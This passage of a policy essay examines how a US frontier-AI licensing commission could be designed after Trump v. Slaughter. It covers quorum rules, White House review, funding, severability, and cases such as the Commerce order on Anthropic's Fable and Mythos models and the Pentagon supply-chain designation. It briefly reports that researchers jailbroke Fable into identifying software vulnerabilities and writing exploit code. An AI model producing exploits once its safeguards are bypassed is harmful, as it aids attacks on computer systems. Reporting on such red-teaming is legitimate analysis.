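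Agencies sometimes prepare for the loss of a quorum by delegating their powers to a smaller group. The labour board did so in 2007, and two members then decided almost 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that they had lacked the authority. An AI statute should specify whether the commission may delegate licensing decisions to a panel or to its staff, because delegation could defeat the quorum rule when too few commissioners remain.

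Strict quorum and supermajority rules also let a minority block action. With a quorum of four, two commissioners could stop all business by not attending. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

### Blocking action and compelling it

These rules can stop a commission from acting, but they can't make it open an investigation, refuse a licence or sue a company that lied about its chips. Whether they protect the public depends on what the law allows when the commission does nothing.

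Under a licensing law, no new run above the threshold could lawfully begin while the commission lacked a quorum. Every large developer would lose from the delay and would press the President to fill the seats, so he would have a reason not to fire anyone in the first place. A quorum rule therefore gives the most protection under licensing, though a long stoppage might also turn Congress against the whole scheme. A President who wanted to halt AI development could also do so by emptying the commission.

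If training may proceed unless the commission objects, a President who dislikes regulation can suspend it by firing two people. Requiring four votes to object would make matters worse, because stopping a dangerous run would be harder than letting it go ahead. Under such a law, Congress would do better to let two commissioners pause a run for a short review. The President could still fire them, but would have to do it quickly and in public.

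Deadlines can make a licensing law permissive. If the statute gives the commission 90 days to decide and treats silence as approval, then once the commission loses its quorum, each pending application is approved automatically when its 90 days run out, unless the commission regains its quorum first.

Congress can write consequences into the law that take effect without a commission vote, although someone must still enforce them. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to decide which hazardous wastes companies could bury, with a ban to take effect if the agency missed its deadlines. An AI statute could likewise set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations if the commission fails to choose one by a deadline. It could also make each licence expire after a year unless four members vote to renew it.

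Courts can help a little, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets them order an agency to do something it has unlawfully failed to do. But the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that this power covers only specific steps the law requires. A judge could order the commission to publish its yearly threshold, but could not fill the commission's empty seats or require it to be vigilant.

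### Procedures, published reasons and White House review

*Slaughter* did not affect rules on how an agency must reach its decisions. Congress could require the AI commission to publish test results before a vote, to record how each member voted and why, and to wait 30 days before a licence takes effect. The waiting period would allow anyone entitled to challenge an approval to go to court before the training run began. It would also let the public read a fired commissioner's dissent while it could still make a difference.

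Congress could also require the commission to disclose contacts with the White House about a pending licence. The Administrative Procedure Act is stricter when an agency must decide a case through a formal hearing: it bans private approaches from interested outsiders. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the ban covers the President and his staff. The decision did not depend on removal protection, because the committee consisted mostly of senior officials whom the President could fire at will. But this is one appeals court's view, and the government could now argue that a President may speak freely to anyone who exercises his power.

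A President can get around such procedures if his aides make their wishes known without naming a company. The commissioners can then quietly stop enforcing a rule or find respectable reasons to change it.

A President can also control rules before the public sees them. Since 1981, ordinary executive agencies have sent their most important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. In February 2025, sixteen months before *Slaughter*, Trump extended that review to many independent agencies through Executive Order 14215, which exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. An AI commission's draft threshold would go to the same office, whose officials could ask for changes without the President firing anyone.

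The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) considers the President's power to oversee independent agencies' rules one good result of *Slaughter*, though it finds other consequences potentially troubling. Outside reviewers might notice if an AI commission's chip-reporting rule conflicted with export controls run by another department. But a developer who failed to persuade the commissioners could also try again at the White House. Reviewers ordinarily have up to 90 days, so a commission that must revise its threshold every year could spend up to a quarter of each year waiting for review.

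The review covers rules but not individual licences. Congress could try to exempt the commission's rules too, as Bennet's bill would have freed the commission it proposed from the budget office's control over information requests. The courts have not settled whether such an exemption would bind a President who objected. Even if it did, a chair who wanted to keep her job could voluntarily submit draft rules for review.

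### Money and lawyers

Presidents also influence agencies through their budgets. Congress can reduce that influence by giving an agency its own source of money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its funds from the Federal Reserve rather than from yearly appropriations by Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funding from the Federal Reserve, but its director has to request it. In February 2025 Russell Vought, who was both the bureau's acting director and the President's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. An AI statute could avoid this problem by sending the commission a fixed sum automatically, though no statute can ensure that unwilling commissioners spend it well.

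Separate funding may now even be a mistake. It used to shield a commission from both the White House and Congress, but if the President controls the commissioners, it mainly frees him from Congress's control over spending, which Gorsuch called Congress's most notable remaining tool. Yearly appropriations would expose the commission to budget fights, but they would give Congress a regular chance to attach conditions.

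A commission with its own lawyers can sue without asking the Attorney General, which matters if the Justice Department isn't interested in the case. The 2025 executive order also limits this freedom by making the legal interpretations of the President and the Attorney General binding on everyone in the executive branch, including the independent agencies. The commission could still send its lawyers to court, but they would have to argue the White House's reading of the statute.

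### Inferior officers and staff

Congress might be able to protect the people who inspect data centres and test models from being fired at will, even if it cannot protect the commissioners. Suppose the commission appoints a chief inspector and may dismiss her only for cause. She would be an inferior officer because the commissioners would supervise her. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to restrict the removal of an inferior officer appointed by a department head, and *Slaughter* did not overrule that decision.

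*Slaughter* may even have removed one objection to the design. Members of the auditors' board lost their protection from removal in 2010 because the SEC commissioners above them seemed to be protected as well. The President could fire AI commissioners at will, so the chief inspector's protection would be the only layer.

The reasoning in *Slaughter* also weighs against removal protections for inferior officers. Roberts quoted Madison on a "chain of dependence" from the President down to the lowest officers. Sotomayor pointed out that a protected inspector breaks this chain just as a protected commissioner does, and the government accepted at oral argument that the "logic" of its position reached inferior officers. Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give Trump direct control over almost all federal employees. The Congressional Research Service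 treats the matter as open, and also asks whether a President could now fire an inferior officer directly instead of through the commission that appointed the officer.

An inspector who only reports findings would have a better chance of keeping protection from at-will firing than one who can order a shutdown. Before *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court described this exception to the president's removal power as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

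Ordinary staff depend on the civil service laws, which protect most federal employees from arbitrary dismissal. Those laws exempt certain posts that involve making or advocating policy, and Presidents have some say in which posts are exempt. Gorsuch cited a 2026 regulation that moved tens of thousands more positions into that category, in independent agencies as well as departments. An engineer who designs safety tests could plausibly end up in it. Congress could respond by stating in the AI statute that inspectors and testers do not make policy.

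Agencies can also cut whole teams. Layoffs at the CFTC in 2025 hit economists, enforcement staff, and people who worked on licensing and supervision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Bill Languishes in Senate, Leaving Tiny CFTC in Limbo*. Setting a minimum number of inspectors in the law would make such cuts harder.

### What happens to the rest of the statute

If Congress gave AI commissioners removal protection anyway and a court struck it down, the court would then have to decide whether the rest of the statute stays in force, a question known as severability. This matters more than usual because some members of Congress might support a powerful AI commission only if the President could not control it.

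When a limit on removing an agency's leaders is unconstitutional, the Supreme Court usually strikes the limit and keeps the agency. It did so for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2010 and for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020, when seven Justices agreed that the bureau could survive without the limit. Courts ask whether Congress would have preferred no agency to one whose leaders the President can remove at will, and they rarely conclude that it would.

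Sotomayor wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress would not have created many of these agencies without independence. Roberts replied in a footnote that this could matter only to severability. He added that if the dissenters now believed Congress would generally have preferred no agency to one without independence, they were free to argue so in a case that raised the question. *Slaughter* did not raise it, so the FTC keeps its powers under commissioners whom the President can fire. An AI commission would probably also keep its licensing power after losing its independence, unless its statute said otherwise.

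Congress can include a fallback clause that specifies what happens if a court invalidates the commissioners' protection from being fired at will. The clause might end the commission's licensing power but keep its reporting duties, or transfer the licensing power to another body. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) that courts should generally follow what a statute says about severability. The budget law in *Bowsher v. Synar* had a fallback of this kind. After the Court barred the Comptroller General from determining the spending cuts, the job passed to a joint committee of Congress, and the cuts then needed a new law.

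A fallback clause has a major advantage over later repeal because it takes effect without a new bill, which the President could veto.

The clause also has a weakness, because a President who dislikes the commission could use it to end the commission's licensing power. He would fire a commissioner, she would sue, and his lawyers would argue that her protection was unconstitutional. If they won, the licensing power would lapse and developers could train whatever they liked. The clause would deter such a President only if it also triggered something he liked less than the commission. For example, a federal AI law might override stricter state laws only while the commission stayed independent. Developers would then have a strong interest in preserving the commission's independence.

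If powers lapse whenever the President fires a commissioner without cause, the clause looks more like a penalty for using a constitutional power, and a court would be more likely to strike it down than a clause triggered by a court's ruling. A clause triggered by a ruling only specifies how judges should treat the remaining text.

### The crypto bill as a test

All of these devices need votes in Congress, and the Clarity Act, a digital currency bill of more than 600 pages, offered an early opportunity to bargain for them. It would have divided oversight of crypto markets between the SEC and the much smaller CFTC, with most of it going to the CFTC (WYSO, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). Both agencies would have had important rules to write.

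Phillips urged senators to withhold those powers unless the bill required each commission to have members from both parties. He thought the Democrats had leverage, because the bill would presumably need seven of their votes and Republicans would be blamed if it failed. He also expected the crypto industry to accept the condition in return for a lasting legal framework. Bloomberg Government reports a similar argument, that the CFTC needs commissioners from both parties for its major rules to last.

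Fortune (2026) reported in January that the Senate Agriculture Committee had approved the bill with only Republican votes, while Democrats complained about the lack of bipartisan support. The Senate Banking Committee later advanced it by 15 votes to 9 and called the result bipartisan. On September 15, 2026, the bill needed 60 votes to move forward in the full Senate and received 49. Fifty senators voted against it, including every Democrat and four Republicans, one of whom was Josh Hawley, who co-wrote two of the AI proposals.

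The Clarity Act's defeat is weak evidence of whether a President's party would trade minority seats for votes. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* describes the main dispute as one over ethics rules to stop officials from profiting from the industry. Trump had reported $1.4 billion in crypto-related income for the previous year. Republicans said they had made more than 100 changes at the Democrats' request, and they rejected a final Democratic counteroffer. Senator Thom Tillis, who voted no, filed a motion that lets the Senate take up the bill again, but one Republican aide told The Block's *'Go time'* (2026) that it was dead.

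Within a day, the chairs of both agencies announced that they would write crypto rules under their existing powers. Analysts at JPMorgan noted that such rules are less durable, since a later administration could change them and companies could challenge them in court. Still, the White House could get much of what it wanted without giving up any seats.

Congress would have a better bargaining position on AI licensing, because no federal agency can license training runs today. A President who wanted that power would need Congress to grant it, and might accept a bipartisan quorum requirement in exchange. The present administration has no reason to make that trade, because it opposes mandatory licensing and has ruled it out by executive order.

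## What would independence buy against political pressure?

The safeguards that remain after *Slaughter* can slow a President down or expose what he does, but he can still fire every commissioner. How much that matters depends on whether commissioners he could not fire would make better decisions about AI.

### What insulation is supposed to do

In theory, a regulator whom the President cannot fire is better able to keep a difficult promise past an election, treat rival companies alike, and report findings the White House dislikes.

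In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described how a government may sincerely announce a policy and later find it convenient to abandon it. People who expect the reversal plan for it. For example, if workers expect a government to let prices rise before an election, they ask for higher wages in advance, and the country gets inflation without extra jobs. The usual remedy is to give the decision to someone who does not face election.

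AI licensing could have the same problem. Suppose a developer must pass a safety test before it releases a model. Preparing for the test costs $200 million and guarantees a pass. Without that work the model fails, and the delay costs the company $1 billion. If the company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the President will get the failure waived, skipping the work costs it $100 million on average, so it doesn't prepare. If the chance is 10 per cent, skipping costs $900 million on average, so it does. The company prepares only when it thinks the chance of a waiver is below 80 per cent, so a regulator's reputation for firmness affects safety even before a model is tested.

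Equal treatment matters more when an industry has few companies. Wilf-Townsend thinks a handful of AI developers may come to hold most of the market, prestige and government contracts, which would give officials strong motives to trade favours with them. He borrows the economist Luigi Zingales's term "Medici vicious circle" for a cycle in which companies use market power to gain political power, then use that to gain more market power. A President might also punish a developer one year and favour it the next.

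Independence would let commissioners resist political pressure but give them no particular reason to do so. They could also use it to defend a mistaken rule for years. And some of the most important government decisions about AI developers in 2026 involved export control and defence procurement, which Presidents direct whether or not a licensing commission exists.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

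On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both versions. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

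*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The concern was reasonable, since Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and almost any human expert.

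But Anthropic also says that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If that is right, an evenly applied rule would have covered several competitors or none, and keeping foreigners away from Fable would not have kept this capability from them.

Outsiders could not check either side's claims, because the government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Just Security could not see why the department had singled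 out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company after an earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and the public had access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which the company said blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power to support government testers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The order may have made the model safer, but the government also used it to win concessions from a company that had no quick way to appeal.

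A protected commission probably could not have stopped the order. Congress has given the executive branch wide powers over exports, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter even if the commission had just licensed Fable for release at home. But the commission could have published its own tests of Fable and its rivals. The Commerce Department, which issued the order, also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose researchers examined Fable's old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but the public had to learn this from the company they were testing. Testers with secure jobs and a duty to publish would have been more useful to the public.

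Much of the trouble also came from the lack of a statute. Just Security observes that private one-off letters may be the department's only tool unless the government considers broader safety rules. A law with published standards and a right to written reasons would have helped Anthropic and the public, even if it were applied by a secretary whom the president could remove.

### The supply-chain designation

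The Pentagon dispute began over a contract. Anthropic let the military use Claude for most purposes but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission for all lawful uses. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes.

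The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that the military would depend on a black box controlled by a hostile company, which might disable or alter the model during an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank aligned with Trump, adds that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Such uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why a defence contractor should be unable to use Claude for unrelated civilian work.

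On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a hearing and misused one of the statutes. By then the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the military has deployed it. Lin also cited a March 4 email, sent the day after the designation, in which Michael told Anthropic "we are very close here" on a contract. She left the department free to choose another vendor.

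A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this act also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. Judge Katsas, who had ruled against the fired members of the two boards in December 2025, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive. He found that the exclusion resulted from the contract dispute, not from Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it dislikes.

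The two judgments are legally compatible because the California statute requires an "adversary". The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In practice, the restrictions on defence work remain in force, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports.

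On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

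An independent AI commission would not have prevented the designation, because the President and his Secretary decide what the military buys, within the limits of procurement law. Its experts could have said in February that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, which would have weakened Michael's memorandum. That would not have helped in the D.C. Circuit, where the case depended on undisputed facts about how the company trains Claude. Judges provided the little restraint there was. Wilf-Townsend notes that a court had blocked the measures before the summer, but Lin's final ruling came exactly six months after the President's post.

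The court record also offers some evidence of how independent agencies behave under pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the SEC both acted on the President's February order. The NRC refused to authorise a Claude model the next day, four months before *Slaughter*, when its members still had statutory protection from removal. Choosing office software is very different from licensing a reactor, and agencies often follow government-wide purchasing instructions. Still, neither agency seems to have waited to find out whether the order was lawful.

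### The FTC's AI policy statement

In the days after *Slaughter*, the Federal Trade Commission issued a policy statement on AI. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026), a critical account, describes the statement's most disputed claim, that the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices could override some state AI laws. The FTC admitted that Congress had never expressly said so. The commission had traditionally worked alongside the states, and its rule on sales of business opportunities expressly leaves in place state laws that are at least as strict.

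Administration officials argue that differing state rules threaten innovation and U.S. competitiveness. They have a point, since a developer sells much the same model in all fifty states. Congress could settle the matter by statute but has not.

Branch treats the statement as an early sign of how *Slaughter* will change the agency, but the timing makes this doubtful. In an executive order of December 2025, six months before the ruling, Trump told the FTC's chair to prepare such a statement. The commission's last two Democrats had lost their seats that March. The Supreme Court's emergency orders had suggested by December that Trump would win, so the expected ruling may have had some influence. But the White House was evidently able to steer the FTC's AI policy before the Justices confirmed that the President could fire its members.

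The statement would probably have been much the same with removal protection. When Trump took office, the former chair's resignation was about to let him fill a third seat on the five-member commission, giving his party a lawful majority. Two Democrats still in office could have published a dissent, which a state defending its AI law might have quoted in court.

That could have helped somewhat, because judges will decide whether the FTC is right. Branch cites *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that agencies have no special authority to declare state law overridden unless Congress delegates it. He notes that a progressive FTC could use the same theory against state laws it considered too weak.

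### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC is the closest existing model for a frontier AI commission, because it decides whether a company may build and run a dangerous technology. Congress created it in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress gave the NRC five members with staggered five-year terms, limited how many could belong to the same party, and allowed them to be removed only for cause.

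After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, an inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny recommended replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with one administrator whom the President could remove. President Carter kept the commission but demoted its chair, Joseph Hendrie, who stayed on as an ordinary member. A reorganisation in 1980 let the chair act alone in a reactor emergency.

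In February 2012 the NRC voted four to one to approve two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, a project to which the Obama administration had offered billions of dollars in loan guarantees. Gregory Jaczko, whom Obama had made chair, voted no because he wanted a binding promise of safety changes after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The President could not lawfully have ended Jaczko's term over that vote. But the vote changed nothing at Vogtle, and Jaczko might have voted the same way without this protection.

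Jaczko's record also shows how politics can influence a protected commission. President Obama and Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, both opposed a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Reid's home state of Nevada. Jaczko had once worked for Reid. As chair, he shut down the staff's review of the project, although a statute required the NRC to approve or reject it. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the commission to resume the review.

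White House pressure on the NRC grew much stronger in 2025. On May 23 President Trump, who wanted to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, signed an executive order that gave the NRC 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors and told it to reconsider its radiation limits. In it he blamed the industry's decline on an overcautious regulator, noting that 133 reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation. Cheap gas and huge cost overruns also explain much of that decline, but many Democrats agreed that the NRC was too slow, and in 2024 Congress had passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties to speed it up.

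Three weeks after the executive order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whom he had first appointed in 2020 and whose current term ran until 2029. Hanson said the President had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". That September Bradley Crowell, a Democrat still on the commission, told senators that he too could lose his job any day.

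If the courts had enforced Hanson's protection, he could have stayed until 2029. That might have mattered in a close vote on a reactor the staff thought unsafe, but no such vote is publicly known. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety review of a reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, well ahead of the original schedule. They may have worked more efficiently or asked fewer questions. The President's order could explain the speed, but so could the ADVANCE Act.

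An AI commission would face political pressure sooner than the NRC did. The NRC had half a century of operating data, and reactor designs change slowly. A model can go from training to release in months, and developers and officials may disagree about what a test result means, so an approval given under pressure would be hard to spot. But if a protected AI commission were as cautious as critics consider the NRC to be, it could delay useful models for years, and voters would have trouble changing that.

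### What researchers have measured

The best-known statistical evidence for insulation comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were the most independent, averaged about 3 per cent inflation a year. New Zealand and Spain, with some of the least independent banks, averaged about 8 per cent. The countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

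Other researchers have questioned whether independence caused the difference. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that countries with a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent central bank and low inflation. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied up to 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992) and found that legal independence went with lower inflation only in industrial countries. In developing countries, the turnover rate of central bank heads predicted inflation better. A removal clause is therefore weak evidence of actual independence where governments ignore it.

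Thomas Drechsel's *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) examines presidential pressure more directly. He collected records of contacts between Presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, and used President Nixon's campaign for easy money before the 1972 election to separate pressure from ordinary conversation. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises American prices by roughly 7 to 8 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on the Nixon episode. That episode also suggests that protection can fail, because Arthur Burns, the chair Nixon pressed, could be removed from the board only for cause.

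Studies of regulatory commissions find that members usually side with their party. Amy Semet's *Political Decision-Making at the National Labor Relations Board* (2016) examined some 3,000 decisions from 1993 to 2007 and found that members' party affiliation helped predict their votes. B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman's *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991) tracked inspections, enforcement actions and other outputs at seven agencies, including the NRC and the FTC, under Presidents Carter and Reagan. All seven agencies responded to political change, and new appointments had more effect than budgets or legislation.

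These results limit what one can expect from removal protection, since Presidents can change a protected agency by filling seats as they fall vacant. But protection may still delay that change by years. It may also deter the White House from pressuring commissioners in the first place, an effect that studies of votes cannot measure.

The firings of 2025 should eventually provide better evidence. For now, their effect is hard to separate from the effects of new chairs, staff cuts and the executive order on White House review, which all reached the same agencies within months.

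The research on central banks is the strongest of this work, but it applies only partly to AI. When a government pressures its central bank, prices rise visibly within a few years. An AI commission might approve unsafe models for a decade without an accident, or refuse safe ones without anyone learning what the country had lost. Independence would therefore be harder to evaluate, and voters would have less reason to defend it. But broken promises are at least as serious a problem in AI as in monetary policy, because the harm may come long after a model is released.

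### The case for leaving the President in charge

Roberts doubted in *Slaughter* that removal protection takes politics out of regulation at all. The Court quoted Justice Scalia, who wrote in a 2009 opinion that independent agencies are "sheltered not from politics but from the President" and often end up serving Congress instead. Kagan made a similar point in her 2001 article.

Independent commissions still face pressure from Congress. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) that the FTC's choice of cases followed the views of the senators who oversaw it. Congress briefly let the agency's funding lapse in 1980 after it angered several industries. Senator Harry Reid's interest in the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain is another example. Members of Congress whose districts depend on data centres would probably take a similar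 interest in an AI commission.

Voters also have a claim to influence a commission. People who wanted more nuclear power in 2024 could vote for a President who promised it, and a commission that ignored him would have frustrated them. The same will be true of AI, where the public has to weigh faster medical research or military strength against the risk of disaster, and experts have no special authority over that choice. This is a strong argument for letting elected officials set the general level of caution, but a weaker one for letting them decide which company gets a licence, since few voters will ever hear about any particular application.

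Presidential control makes officials accountable only if the public can see their decisions. In the Fable case, everyone knew which department to blame, as Hamilton would have wanted, but nobody outside the government and the company could read the order or judge its reasons. A commission required to publish its votes would have been easier to hold accountable, even with five members.

The most practical objection to a commission is that it would be slow. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, whereas five commissioners who must give notice, hear the company and vote could take weeks. If the jailbreak had let anyone attack a power grid, that delay could have been disastrous. Congress could partly solve this by copying the NRC, whose chair has been able to act alone in an emergency since 1980. An AI commission's chair could suspend a model for, say, 14 days, after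 which the order would lapse unless the members confirmed it. The President could still act under his own emergency and export powers.

The administration has meanwhile built its own oversight system around the President. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

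Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton once chaired the SEC, but in his current post the President can remove him at any time, for any reason. He has no fixed term that would outlast an election, and no colleagues from the other party who could publish a dissent. Because the accord isn't legally binding, Trump could excuse one of the six companies from it, or drop it, without a vote or a published reason.

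## What would independence buy against industry pressure?

A commissioner the President cannot fire may still come to depend on the firms she regulates. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve its industry rather than the public, can make rules too strict as well as too weak. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. If applying for a training licence cost $50 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue could easily pay it, but a start-up might never apply.

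Regulatory capture is usually partial. The Tobin Project, a research organisation, considers full capture rare, if it exists at all. It also finds much of the older evidence of capture too weak, because those studies relied on selected history and simple correlations. That is a reason to be cautious about any single story of a company getting its way.

### How companies influence a regulator

In *Insulating Agencies*, Barkow (2010) found it curious that lawyers focus on removal protection, because the people who design independent agencies often worry more about industry than about the President. The paper describes several ways companies gain influence.

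An agency has to understand how an industry works and what it can do, and often only the companies have that information. Companies also talk to officials far more than anyone else does. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of the EPA's rules on toxic air pollution, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found that industry averaged more than 80 informal contacts per rule before the agency published a draft, while public-interest groups averaged fewer than one.

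The prospect of a job in industry can also make officials more lenient or tougher. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later employed them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) that SEC lawyers who left for firms that defend clients against the SEC had tended to bring tougher cases, perhaps to show off their skill.

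Companies also lobby the members of Congress who oversee an agency and set its budget. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, recalled constant threats of budget cuts when the agency pursued aggressive rules, including those on auditor independence. The commissioners were assumed to be protected from removal, but that did not protect the agency's budget.

Litigation also favours industry. A large company can sue over almost any decision that hurts it, while public-interest groups can challenge only a few. Barkow notes that an agency that wants to stay out of court therefore has a reason to cooperate with the companies.

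Finally, a company can ask the President to overrule or dismiss a regulator. This is the one route that removal protection obstructs.

| Route | What it could look like in compute oversight | Does removal protection help? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The commission relies on a chip maker's own data to decide which chips to register | No |
| Job prospects | An inspector hopes to work for the developer whose data centre she inspects | No |
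| Congressional committees | A developer persuades a committee to hold hostile hearings on a delayed licence | No |
| Budget | Cloud companies persuade Congress to cut the money for inspections | No |
| Litigation | A developer challenges every new threshold | No |
| The White House | A chief executive asks the President to replace a commissioner | Yes, until her term ends |

The imbalance between regulator and industry would be severe in compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls chip exports for the Commerce Department, had a budget of about $190 million in 2024. In one quarter of 2026, licensed chip sales to China by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, were more than twelve times that amount.

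Barkow thinks that capture is most likely when all the powerful interests are on one side, and that other designs may suit disputes between them. Chip exports divide the industry, since Nvidia wants to sell to China and some other technology leaders would rather block the sales. Domestic licensing would probably divide it less, because every large developer would want quick approvals for its own training runs.

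### How the United States came to sell AI chips to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The Commerce Department can allow or block these sales without asking Congress. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the department does not have to invite public comments, and opponents have little chance of challenging a decision in court.

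Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for it anyway. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against the restriction and met President Trump in July. Within days Nvidia announced the government had promised to grant licences. In August Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent of the revenue and that Huang had talked him down to 15.

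In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the far more capable H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government would take a 25 per cent cut, according to Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025). The next month BIS issued a rule under which it would review applications to export the chip case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

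The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The law forbids fees for export licences, so the government collected its share as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

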